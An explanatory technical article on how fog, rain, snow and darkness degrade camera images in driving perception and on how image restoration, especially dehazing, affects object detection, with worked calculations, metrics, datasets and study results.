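# Bad weather and darkness in camera-based driving perception, and the limits of image restoration

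## How a driving system uses camera images, and where restoration fits

Self-driving vehicles, and vehicles that brake automatically when a driver is inattentive, use cameras to detect the people and traffic around them. Cameras are cheap and record enough colour and fine detail to tell a cyclist from a signpost. But fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare degrade the image, so software that reliably detects pedestrians on a bright afternoon can miss them on the same street on a foggy morning.

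Engineers can repair the image before the software analyses it, train the software on images from bad conditions, add sensors such as radar, or keep the vehicle parked until the weather improves. Image repair, known as restoration, has a large research literature, much of which judges a repaired image by how closely it resembles a clear photograph. But in driving, restoration needs to help the system detect more road users and detect them sooner. Road users here are the people and vehicles in or near the road that a driving system must notice, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

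### From light to brakes

An image starts as light that bounces off a pedestrian's coat, crosses the air in front of the car and enters the lens, sometimes through a wet windscreen. The lens focuses the light on the sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells (pixels). During the exposure, each pixel builds up charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. A mosaic of colour filters covers the chip, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. The sensor outputs a raw image, which has one noisy number per pixel.

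An image signal processor, usually a dedicated circuit, turns the raw image into a finished one. It fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, corrects for the tint of the light source, smooths noise and sharpens edges. It also compresses the brightness range, often from twelve or more bits per pixel to eight, which leaves 256 levels per colour. This compression can erase faint differences in dark areas.

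Most restoration methods start from the finished image, but some low-light methods start from raw sensor data. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, class these methods as part of image formation rather than enhancement. They also note that raw formats differ between sensors, so later processing depends on the camera.

The finished frame then goes to the detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object and assigns it a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops boxes below a chosen confidence. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving, and the planner uses those tracks to decide whether to steer, slow down or brake. Some newer systems use a single network trained to produce a planned path from the image, but experiments on restoration mostly use the modular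 design, which produces boxes that can be scored.

A rough calculation shows how a late detection can turn a safe stop into a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with a pedestrian in its lane 30 metres ahead. Assume half a second between detection and full braking, and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The car covers 7 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres while braking, so it stops 9 metres short of the pedestrian. If the detector finds the pedestrian one second later, the car hits them at about 29 km/h. If it never finds them, the car hits them at 50 km/h. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 m/s², and the car would then need 31 metres to stop, one metre more than it has, even with prompt detection.

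Missing an object in a single frame matters little, because at 30 frames a second the car travels less than half a metre between frames, and the tracker can usually fill in the missing detection. But in bad weather, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame still hides them in the next.

### Restoration and the cascade

Restoration is any processing meant to turn a degraded image into the one the camera would have captured in clear weather and good light. Dehazing (or defogging) removes the effects of haze and fog. Mixed-weather removal uses one network for several kinds of weather, and low-light enhancement brightens and denoises images taken in the dark. A cascade runs a restoration network first and passes its output to a separate detector. The practical advantage is that the detector can stay unchanged.

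Restoring each image adds processing time. Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, timed five defogging methods on frames of 1024 by 2048 pixels. A simple contrast filter took 0.055 seconds per frame, and the slowest network took 1.25 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. Smaller frames or newer hardware than their 2018 graphics card would cut these times, but in this test even the contrast filter was too slow for a 30 Hz camera, which delivers a frame every 0.033 seconds.

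*Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) raises a more basic question about whether dehazing should improve recognition at all. Dehazing makes objects more distinct, but it only reprocesses the pixels it receives and adds no new information about the scene. It can still help by putting the existing information into a form that a detector trained on clear images can use. How much this helps depends on what else could close the gap between the hazy images and the clear ones used in training, which is why the training arrangements described below matter.

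### Scoring a restored image

Two scores dominate the restoration literature, and both compare the restored image with a clean reference image of the same scene. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error. For 8-bit images,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. A typical error of 10 brightness levels gives 28 decibels, and halving the error adds 6. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern:

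SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k)].

μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c and k prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

These scores require a reference image, and nobody can photograph a busy street with and without fog while everything else stays the same. Researchers therefore mostly compute them on synthetic degradation, which is fog, rain, snow or darkness added to a clear image by a program. The scores also match human judgement poorly. For *Benchmarking Single Image Dehazing and Beyond* (2017), Li, Ren and colleagues asked 100 people to compare the output of nine dehazing methods. On ten synthetic outdoor images, the method that people ranked best for thorough haze removal had a PSNR of 14.8, close to the lowest. The method with the highest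 PSNR, 24.5, ranked near the bottom for haze removal but best for realism.

Neither score directly measures detection performance. Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, argues more generally that robust detection requires information useful to the detector, which a visually plausible image may not contain.

### Scoring detection and segmentation

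Suppose a set of test images contains ten pedestrians, and a detector draws eight boxes labeled "pedestrian", six around real pedestrians and two around posts. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, 6/10 or 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. For example, the detector might then find eight of the ten pedestrians but also produce eight false alarms. For a vehicle, the missed pedestrians are the obvious danger, but false alarms are also a problem because they make the car brake unnecessarily.

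Whether a drawn box counts as matching a pedestrian depends on its overlap with the true box, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and a drawn box of the same size is 10 pixels to one side, the IoU is 0.6. For a distant pedestrian only 10 pixels wide, a 5-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33.

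Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the confidence threshold is lowered. The mean of this value over all classes, called mean average precision (mAP), is the standard detection score. In mAP@0.5, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 is the average over ten IoU limits rising from 0.5 to 0.95.

mAP has blind spots that matter on a road. It scores frames one by one, so it has no term for delay, and a missed pedestrian 15 metres ahead costs as much as one 80 metres ahead. Nor do scores carry over between test sets. The detector that Aryashad and colleagues used reached 25.6% on clear images from one driving dataset and 37.3% on foggy images from another. Fog did not help it; the images and labels simply differed.

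Some studies measure segmentation instead of boxes. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person, but does not separate one person from the next. Its usual score is mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, proposed a task that also gives each countable object its own identity, so that every pixel carries a class and, for people and vehicles, an instance number. Their score, panoptic quality, pairs a predicted segment with a true one only if their IoU exceeds 0.5. For each class it is

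PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched pairs) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN),

where TP counts matched pairs, FP predicted segments without a match and FN true segments without a match. In the pedestrian example, with an average IoU of 0.8 for the six matches, PQ would be 4.8 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.53.

### Four ways to train and test

Claims that restoration "improves detection in fog" can rest on different comparisons. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) tested four arrangements of a segmentation network and three dehazing methods on 101 real photographs of foggy roads. For the arrangements in the last two rows, they further trained the segmentation network, already trained on clear-weather images, on 498 images with synthetic fog.

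| Network trained on | Images at test time | What the score measures | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | Degraded | The damage done by the weather | 34.9 |
| Clear images | Restored | A cascade with an unchanged network | 29.3–34.7 |
| Restored images | Restored | A cascade whose network has adapted to the restorer's output | 36.6–37.4 |
| Degraded images | Degraded | Training alone, without restoration | 37.8 |

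The gap between the two bottom rows is too small to be conclusive. When the researchers trained with lighter fog, one dehazing method scored higher, at 38.3 against 37.6. The gap between a network trained with fog and one trained without it is much more consistent.

A fair test compares restoration with a detector trained on degraded images. A restoration network has usually learned from thousands of bad-weather images, so if the detector has seen none, gains attributed to restoration might have come from training the detector on such images instead. In Pei and colleagues' heaviest synthetic haze, their image classifier's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 21.7%. The best dehazing method raised it to 42.5%, but training on hazy images raised it to 51.9%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators*, likewise judge that restoring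 images first generally performs worse than training directly on degraded ones. Such training also adds no processing time per frame.

Many benchmarks, including the one by Aryashad and colleagues, nonetheless keep one detector fixed and vary only the restoration. This works well for ranking restoration methods, but it cannot show whether a vehicle should use any of them.

Tests of the alternative, training the detector on foggy images, can also be too generous. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset, trains a separate detector for each fog density, but a car on the road would need one that works at every density and in clear air. The comparison should therefore also cover clear-weather performance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, a detector trained on an equal mix of clear and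 foggy images did better in fog but lost 9.1% of its mAP in clear conditions. Researchers can also combine the two methods by restoring the images given to a fog-trained detector. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), restoration made less difference to how steady the scores stayed across fog levels when the detector had been trained on fog.

### The test sets

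Five collections of images recur in this research.

- Foggy Cityscapes is synthetic. Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to 20,550 real street photographs, at five densities with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50, and provided boxes for eight classes of people and vehicles in a refined subset of 550.
- RTTS is real: 4,322 hazy images from the web, mostly of traffic, in which Li and colleagues drew 41,203 boxes for people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. They set aside 11,606 of those boxes as too difficult to score.
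- ACDC is real. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 driving images, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, and labelled every pixel with one of 19 classes. A later edition adds panoptic labels and supports detection.
- DAWN is real. Kenk and Hassaballah (2020), in *DAWN*, gathered 1,000 traffic images from the web, in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with 7,845 boxes.
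- ExDark is real but is not a driving set. Loh and Chan's 7,363 low-light images, indoors and out, have 23,710 boxes in 12 classes that include cats and cups; 7,460 of the boxes mark people.

The datasets of real images have few boxes for some of the classes that matter most for safety. Cars make up 82% of the boxes in DAWN, and by its published percentages only about 480 boxes show people and about 110 show bicycles or motorcycles. RTTS has 18,413 scored boxes for cars and 534 for bicycles. Because mAP gives each class equal weight, finding or missing a few dozen bicycles can noticeably change the overall result, so a one-point lead on such a dataset is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

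ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint, but the two come from separate drives with different traffic, so the clear image cannot serve as a pixel-by-pixel reference for PSNR. Annotators used the clear images and the surrounding video to label regions they could not identify from the bad-weather image alone. Some of the regions a network misses in ACDC were therefore never discernible in the image it was given.

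## How fog, rain and snow damage the image

Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, far too small for a camera to resolve individually. They reduce the light reaching the lens from a pedestrian by deflecting some of it away. They also deflect daylight into the lens, which covers the scene with a pale veil. Distant rain and snow have much the same effect. Close to the camera, though, a single drop or flake can cover whole pixels and replace the light from whatever is behind it. This limits what any restoration method can do, because an opaque snowflake leaves no trace in the image of what it hides, whereas a veil leaves a weakened copy of the scene.

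### The scattering model

Take one pixel, pointed at an object d metres away. Let J be the brightness the pixel would record in clear air, and I the brightness it records in fog. In a thin slice of fog of thickness Δx, the droplets deflect a fraction βΔx of the light passing through. β is the attenuation coefficient, measured per metre: at β = 0.06, each metre of fog removes about 6% of the remaining light. Over many slices the loss compounds, and the fraction that reaches the camera, the transmission, is

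t = exp(−βd).

The same droplets scatter daylight towards the camera. If the daylight is equally strong all along the line of sight, a slice at distance x adds Aβ Δx of brightness, of which a fraction exp(−βx) survives the trip to the lens. Adding up the slices between the camera and the object gives A(1 − t), which is the airlight. A is the brightness the pixel would record if it looked into endless fog, so it can be read off the sky near the horizon. The two contributions together give

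I = J t + A(1 − t).

The German physicist Harald Koschmieder published this theory of visibility in 1924, and it is often called Koschmieder's law. In a colour image, the law applies to red, green and blue separately. Many dehazing methods estimate t and A, then solve the equation for J.

Two neighbouring patches at the same distance, such as a coat and the wall beside it, receive the same airlight. When one subtracts their brightnesses the airlight cancels, leaving

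I₁ − I₂ = t (J₁ − J₂).

Fog therefore shrinks the difference between a pedestrian and the background by exactly the factor t.

Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility rather than by β. *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy* (2018) gives the definition of the International Commission on Illumination: the greatest distance at which an observer can recognise a black object of suitable size against the horizon sky by day. For a black object J is zero, so its contrast with the sky is simply t. With the usual threshold of 5%, visibility V satisfies exp(−βV) = 0.05, and

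V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β.

By definition, fog reduces visibility to under 1 km, which corresponds to a β above 0.003. A β of 0.01, one of the standard settings in Foggy Cityscapes, gives a visibility of about 300 metres, which is fairly thin fog for city driving. The densest fog in *FogDrive* has a β of 0.06, or a visibility of 50 metres.

### A pedestrian in 50-metre fog

Suppose that in clear air a pedestrian differs from the background by 40 brightness levels on a linear scale from 0 to 255, where doubling the light doubles the value.

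| Distance | t at 300 m visibility | Difference left (levels) | t at 50 m visibility | Difference left (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.90 | 36 | 0.55 | 22 |
| 30 m | 0.74 | 30 | 0.17 | 6.6 |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 24 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 100 m | 0.37 | 15 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

At 50 metres in the denser fog, the pedestrian and the background differ by two levels in an 8-bit image, and the tone curve that a camera applies to bright regions can reduce that to one. At 100 metres they differ by a tenth of a level, so they will usually round to the same number. A 12-bit raw image has steps sixteen times finer, but a difference of one or two of those steps is generally smaller than the sensor's noise.

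The quoted visibility also overstates how far away a pedestrian can be seen, because a pedestrian is rarely a black shape against the sky. If A is 200 levels, a contrast of 5% is about 10 levels, and this pedestrian drops below it at about 25 metres in "50-metre" fog, which is less than the 31 metres the car in the earlier braking example needed to stop on a wet road. The 5% figure is a convention about human eyesight, and a detector's limit could be higher or lower.

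Distance also makes the pedestrian smaller in the image. The simulated cameras in *FogDrive* spread 1,280 pixels over a 100-degree view, so an adult 50 metres away appears about 18 pixels tall and 5 wide. A car at the same distance is more than three times as wide, which gives the detector many more pixels to pick up a faint difference from.

### What the model leaves out

The equation uses a single β for the whole scene. Real fog drifts in banks and often thickens near the ground, so a pedestrian 40 metres away can be harder to see than a van at 60. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes simulators that imitate this by varying β with height or with random noise patterns, but most synthetic training fog is still uniform.

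The model also treats deflected light as lost, but some of it scatters again and reaches the lens from a slightly different direction, which softens edges and puts halos around headlights. The equation cannot reproduce these effects because it computes each pixel from that pixel's own J and distance. Simulating the full path of the light is possible, but Mohamed and Huang note that it takes a lot of memory and time.

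At night, street lamps and the car's own headlights light the fog instead of even daylight, so the airlight A varies in strength and colour across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues, who used the equation to build Foggy Cityscapes, restrict the constant-airlight assumption to daytime. Fog still adds a veil of light after dark. In camera measurements for *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), the brightest frames came from fog both by day and by night.

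Even in daylight, simulators can get A wrong. Fog looks white or grey because its droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and scatter all colours about equally, yet Mohamed and Huang found blue and green tints in established synthetic datasets. They developed a colour-neutral estimate of A and combined it with better distance maps. In 440 paired comparisons with an established method, people preferred the new images 93% of the time. The comparisons tested appearance, but they suggest that detectors trained on older synthetic fog have learned from colours that real fog seldom has.

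### Rain in the air

*Photometric Model of a Rain Drop* shows that each raindrop acts as a wide-angle lens, redirecting light from a large part of the surroundings to the camera. The drop's brightness therefore depends only weakly on what is directly behind it. Since the surroundings usually include some sky, a drop tends to look bright against a dark coat and to disappear against a pale wall.

The visibility of rain depends on the camera. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second and passes its own width in 0.3 milliseconds. It supplies only 3% of the light a pixel collects in a 10-millisecond exposure and leaves a long, faint streak, but in a 1-millisecond exposure it supplies 30% and leaves a short, bright one. Garg and Nayar, in *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, showed that a suitable exposure time and depth of field can reduce or even remove visible rain without altering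 the scene. A vehicle has less freedom to choose these settings, because at 50 km/h it travels 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, enough to blur nearby objects.

A drop's effect on the image also depends on its distance from the camera. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the air in front of the camera into three zones, following earlier work by Garg and Nayar. In the nearest zone, a drop's image is at least one pixel wide, and its visibility depends on exposure time rather than distance. This zone ends at a distance of z₁ = 2fa, where f is the focal length in pixels and a is the drop's radius. For a 2 mm drop and the *FogDrive* camera, that is about a metre. In the next zone, visibility is inversely proportional to distance. Beyond a second limit, individual drops no longer register, and together they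 form a veil like fog.

Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in one model. They first compute the veiled scene, B = J t + A(1 − t), and then place the visible particles in front of it:

I = αO + (1 − α)B.

O is the brightness of the particle and α is its opacity, the share of the pixel's light that comes from the particle. For the faint streak above, α is 0.03. If the drop's brightness is 200 and the coat's is 50, the streak brightens the coat by 4.5 levels and reduces its contrast by only 3%. Most of the harm comes from the added pattern of false edges. As α approaches 1, the scene term approaches zero.

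### Water on the glass, spray and wet roads

A falling raindrop is gone by the next frame, but a drop stuck to the lens or windscreen can cover the same part of the view for seconds, too long for a tracker to keep following a hidden object. From a camera 5 centimetres behind the windscreen, a 5 mm drop spans nearly 6 degrees, while a pedestrian 30 metres away spans about 1. The camera focuses on distant objects, so the drop appears as a blurred patch containing a distorted image of the surroundings. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) warns that a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera of any resolution.

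In a small test in Linz, Austria, described in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) mounted a camera on the outside of a research car and recorded a scene with a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each condition. Their detector found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather and in 8.3% of frames in rain. Blowing a curtain of air across the lens in the rain raised this to 41.6%, so water on the lens caused a large part of the loss. The rest could come from drops the air failed to clear or from the rain itself, and a test with a single scene and an old, lightweight detector (YOLOv4-tiny) cannot separate the two.

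The American Automobile Association's *Rained Out* (2021) tested complete braking systems in production cars. In simulated moderate to heavy rain, cars approaching a stopped vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph. Lane-keeping systems let the car cross the markings 69% of the time. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, a nozzle simulated the rain by spraying the windscreen, so the test covered water on the glass but not rain in the air or a slippery road. Emergency braking often uses radar as well as a camera, and the collision figures do not isolate the camera's contribution.

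Tyres throw up spray, a cloud of fine droplets that is densest behind trucks. It acts as a moving patch of fog and wets the camera lens of any car that follows. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, but *Video Based Simulation of Daytime and Nighttime Rain Affecting Driver Visibility* notes that water collecting on the road changes how light reaches the driver. A film of water acts as a rough mirror, so a tail light gains a long red reflection below it and lane markings can vanish under the glare. Because these reflections are part of the scene itself, removing every raindrop from the image would leave them in place.

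### Falling and settled snow

Snowflakes are larger than most raindrops, far less transparent, and slower. When the car is stationary, a 5 mm flake falling at 1 metre per second covers a pixel for 5 milliseconds. If the exposure is no longer than that, α for a dense flake is close to 1, and the pixel records almost nothing of the scene behind it. A flake near the lens can hide a distant pedestrian's head or legs completely, though usually for only a frame or two. Heavy snowfall also veils distant objects, as rain does.

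Settled snow changes the scene itself by covering kerbs, lane markings and the edge of the pavement. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate segmentation network for each condition in ACDC, the dataset of real driving images. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which they attribute to the two surfaces looking alike when covered. Pavement reached an IoU of 70.9% in snow, against 77.4% in both fog and rain. A car that misjudges where the road ends may also be wrong about whether a pedestrian is standing on it.

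### Detection loss as fog thickens

*FogDrive* measured how vehicle detection declines as synthetic fog thickens, and *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) did the same for pedestrians by adding fog to real street images from the KITTI dataset. Both used detectors trained only on clear images.

| Visibility | Vehicles, mAP@0.5 (*FogDrive*) | Pedestrians, average precision (*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion*) |
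|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| 165 m | 0.561 | – |
| 100 m | 0.459 | – |
| 75 m | – | 0.41 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.39 |
| 30 m | – | 0.37 |

At 50 metres visibility, the vehicle detector lost 61% of its score and the pedestrian detector 9%. The pedestrian detector probably lost less because the people it could detect were close, not because pedestrians are easier to see in fog. *FogDrive* labels vehicles out to 100 metres and sets half its scenes at night. The pedestrian detector scored only 0.43 without fog, so it was already failing on many of the harder cases. At 15 metres in 50-metre fog, t is still 0.41. Losses in fog are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far away the objects were.

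Lost light cannot explain the whole drop in the detector's score in *FogDrive* either. At 100 metres visibility, the score had already fallen by a third, even though every labelled vehicle was within the visibility limit. Part of the drop must come from the images being washed out and unlike those the detector was trained on, and that part is in principle recoverable.

The detector mostly failed by missing vehicles. Between clear air and the densest fog, its recall fell from 0.62 to 0.25, while its precision fell only from 0.81 to 0.69. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* found the same pattern for drones, with the remaining boxes still overlapping their targets well (mean IoU near 0.75 at every fog level). As contrast falls, the detector's confidence drops below the threshold.

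Studies disagree about how steadily this happens. The drone study found the steepest losses in light to moderate fog. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), which ran six detectors on KITTI images with simulated weather, found a linear decline in fog and an irregular one in rain. The *FogDrive* scores also fall almost linearly as β increases. Differences in target distance may explain the disagreement. If most targets are equally far away, they fall below the confidence threshold at about the same fog density, whereas vehicles spread along a street are lost gradually as the fog thickens.

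### Losses in real weather, by class

The most detailed recent figures for real weather come from Mahin, Das and colleagues' *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. The table shows the range across the five detectors of the relative loss in average precision, compared with clear BDD100K images. They recorded any improvement as zero.

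| Class | Fog (%) | Rain (%) | Snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9–13 | 21–27 | 1–11 |
| Car | 0–11 | 6–15 | 0–0.5 |
| Truck | 0–12 | 2–39 | 24–40 |
| Bus | 0 | 51–68 | 45–66 |

Detectors did worse on people than on cars in every condition. YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, found 55% of labelled people in clear weather and 42% in rain, with almost the same precision in both.

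The bus figures are less reliable because the foggy images contain only 23 buses, and the Swiss buses in ACDC look different from the American ones the detectors were trained on. The change of dataset also affects every other number in the table, and could hide a real loss of performance in fog.

That may partly explain why fog looks so mild here. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* compared a detector's confidence in vehicles under dry, foggy and rainy conditions and found that fog reduced it the most. The fog in ACDC may have been thinner, but nobody measured its density.

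Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores stayed calibrated, meaning that about 70% of boxes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. For the three YOLO models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. This is useful to a planner, but the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, so a pedestrian it misses entirely does not affect the result.

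Cyclists are missing from most of this evidence. Mahin and colleagues tested four classes, none of them bicycles or riders, and *FogDrive* leaves out two-wheelers as well as pedestrians. The ACDC segmentation scores do cover them, for networks trained on each condition:

| Class | Fog (IoU, %) | Rain (IoU, %) | Snow (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Person | 53.5 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
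| Bicycle | 40.1 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Rider | 32.1 | 33.4 | 35.9 |

Cars score about 7 points lower in fog than in rain or snow, people 17 to 25 points lower, and bicycles 26 to 29. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that the small classes suffer from the combination of low contrast and low resolution, since many of the people and bicycles are far away. Riders score poorly in all three conditions, so fog cannot be the main reason for their low scores. The gap between cars and people remains even though these networks had trained on real fog.

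## How dehazing works

The scattering equation, I = J t + A(1 − t), gives the brightness I of a hazy pixel from the object's clear-air brightness J, the transmission t and the airlight brightness A. Dehazing has to recover J when only I is known.

Suppose A is 220 and a grey pixel has a value of 190. A pale wall of brightness 190 right in front of the camera would fit the equation exactly, and so would a van of brightness 160 seen at t = 0.5 or a dark coat of brightness 95 seen at t = 0.24. In fog with 50 metres visibility, the van would be 12 metres away and the coat 24.

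Even with three colour channels, a single hazy image has too few measurements to determine the haze-free image. An image of N pixels supplies 3N measurements, but dehazing needs three colour values and a transmission for every pixel, plus three values for the atmospheric light A, which makes 4N + 3 unknowns (He, Sun and Tang, 2011, *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*).

Some early methods used extra measurements, such as photographs through a polarising filter at different angles, pictures of the same place in different weather, or a 3D model of the scene. A moving car rarely has any of these. Single-image methods instead rely on an assumption about what clear scenes look like, called a prior. One method from 2008 assumed that clear images have high local contrast and raised the contrast as far as it could, which produced garish colours. Another assumed that shading and transmission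 vary independently, but it needed colour variation that dense fog washes out.

### The dark channel prior

Kaiming He and colleagues based their prior on the observation that, in clear outdoor photographs, almost any small patch outside the sky contains a pixel with a value close to zero in at least one colour channel. The pixel may lie in a shadow, on a dark object such as a tree trunk, or on a strongly coloured object such as a red car, which reflects little blue. In 5,000 clear daytime photographs with the sky cut out, the lowest value was zero in about 75% of patches and below 25 in 90%.

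Fog fills these dark spots with airlight. If a spot that should be black reads 100, the airlight has supplied those 100 levels, and the spot becomes a gauge of how much haze lies in front of it. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the dark channel. At each pixel, take the lowest of the red, green and blue values, then the lowest such value in the 15 × 15 patch around it.
2. Estimate A. Find the 0.1% of pixels with the highest dark-channel values, which usually lie in the thickest haze, and pick the brightest of them in the original image. The brightest pixel of the whole image would be a worse choice, because a sunlit white car can outshine the fog.
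3. Estimate the transmission. Divide the image by A, colour by colour, and compute the dark channel D of the result. Then t = 1 − 0.95 D.
4. Refine the transmission map so that its edges follow the edges in the image.
5. Invert the equation: J = (I − A) / max(t, 0.1) + A.

Step 3 follows from the scattering equation. Dividing the equation by A gives I/A = t (J/A) + 1 − t. At the darkest point of the patch, J is near zero, so the first term is negligible and I/A is about 1 − t. The factor 0.95 leaves a little haze because scenery with none looks unnatural to people.

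If A = 220 and the darkest value in a patch is 176, then D = 176/220 = 0.8 and t = 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24. A pixel of 190 in that patch becomes (190 − 220)/0.24 + 220 = 95, which matches the dark coat among the three candidates above. Without the factor 0.95, t would be 0.20 and the pixel would become 70, so a setting chosen to make photographs look natural changes the result by 25 levels.

Refinement is necessary because step 3 assumes that everything in a patch is equally far away. A patch that contains both the edge of a nearby car and the distant street behind it violates this assumption and leaves a halo around the car. Smaller patches reduce the halos but more often contain no dark pixel, which oversaturates the colours. He and colleagues kept the larger patch and adjusted the map so that neighbouring pixels of similar colour received similar transmissions. This took 10 to 20 seconds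 for an image of 600 by 400 pixels on a desktop computer of the time. The version that Aryashad and colleagues timed took 0.29 seconds for a much larger frame.

Dividing by t magnifies everything in the pixel, including sensor noise, so step 5 sets a floor of 0.1 on t, which caps the magnification at ten. The floor also limits how much contrast can be recovered. In 50-metre fog, t drops below 0.1 beyond 38 metres, so the pedestrian from the earlier example, 50 metres away with 2 levels of contrast left, would get back at most 20 of the original 40.

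### White vans, sky and headlights

Roads contain many objects that break the prior. Suppose a white van with a brightness of 200 in all three colours stands 35 metres away in fairly thin fog, with t = 0.70. The camera records its side as 206. If the patch contains nothing darker, the method computes t = 1 − 0.95 × 206/220 = 0.11 and restores the white side to 93, a dark grey. Patches near the windows and tyres contain dark pixels, so the estimate there is much better and the van comes out blotchy, which refinement only partly corrects.

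Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving white marble as an example, and reply that haze is hardly visible on such surfaces. That is true of the hazy photograph, but the method still changes those surfaces. A detector would receive an image in which a white van looks less like the real one than it did before processing.

The sky also has no dark pixels, so the method gives it a transmission near zero, which is correct for something so distant. But using a single A for the whole image causes errors when the sky's brightness varies. If A is 220 and the sun makes the sky 220 on one side and 210 on the other, dividing by the transmission floor of 0.1 turns the difference of 10 into 100, and the dimmer side comes out at 120. He and colleagues show a failure of this kind.

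Headlights can be brighter than A. A pixel of 240 in a headlight's glow gives a slightly negative transmission, which the floor raises to 0.1, and the inversion then returns 420, above the maximum of 255. The glow becomes a solid white disc that hides any detail it contained. A glow wider than the patch can also cause step 2 to set A to the brightness of the lamp. The veil between the lamps is then dim by comparison, so the method leaves most of it in place. Heydari, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *HistoFusionNet* that night scenes often violate the assumptions of such methods.

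### Networks that estimate the haze

Neural networks replaced the fixed rule with one learned from examples. DehazeNet, from 2016, still estimates the transmission and uses the scattering equation for the rest. Pei and colleagues describe four stages, the first of which extracts features from the image. The second filters those features at several scales. The third takes the local extreme of each feature, much as the dark channel takes the minimum of a patch, and the fourth converts the result into a transmission. MSCNN first predicts a coarse transmission map from the whole image and then sharpens it with a second network. It did best of the dehazing networks in Pei and colleagues' heaviest haze.

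These networks learn to get t right, but an error in t and a separate error in A can compound when the program inverts the equation. AOD-Net, from 2017, avoids this by folding both quantities into one variable, K. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

J = K I − K + b, where K = [(I − A)/t + (A − b)] / (I − 1).

The constant b is usually 1. Substituting the second formula into the first gives back the ordinary inversion. For the worked pixel, I = 0.745, A = 0.863 and t = 0.24, which gives K = 2.46 and J = 0.373, or 95 on the 0–255 scale.

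AOD-Net outputs K for each pixel and never computes t or A. Training compares the finished image with the clear one, so the network can offset an error in one quantity with an error in the other. AOD-Net is also small enough for other researchers to attach it to a detector and train the two together.

### Networks that output the clear image

Most later networks drop the equation and map the hazy image directly to a clear one. Many have a U-shaped design. The first half shrinks the image in stages while computing more features at each position, so that the network can use information from large parts of the scene. The second half enlarges the image again, using shortcuts that carry fine detail over from the first half.

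The networks differ mainly in how they combine information from different places. A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood. ConvIR, the representative restoration network in *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), relies on convolutions. DehazeFormer is a transformer, so it uses attention, which computes each output as a weighted mixture of other positions and sets the weights by how closely their features match.

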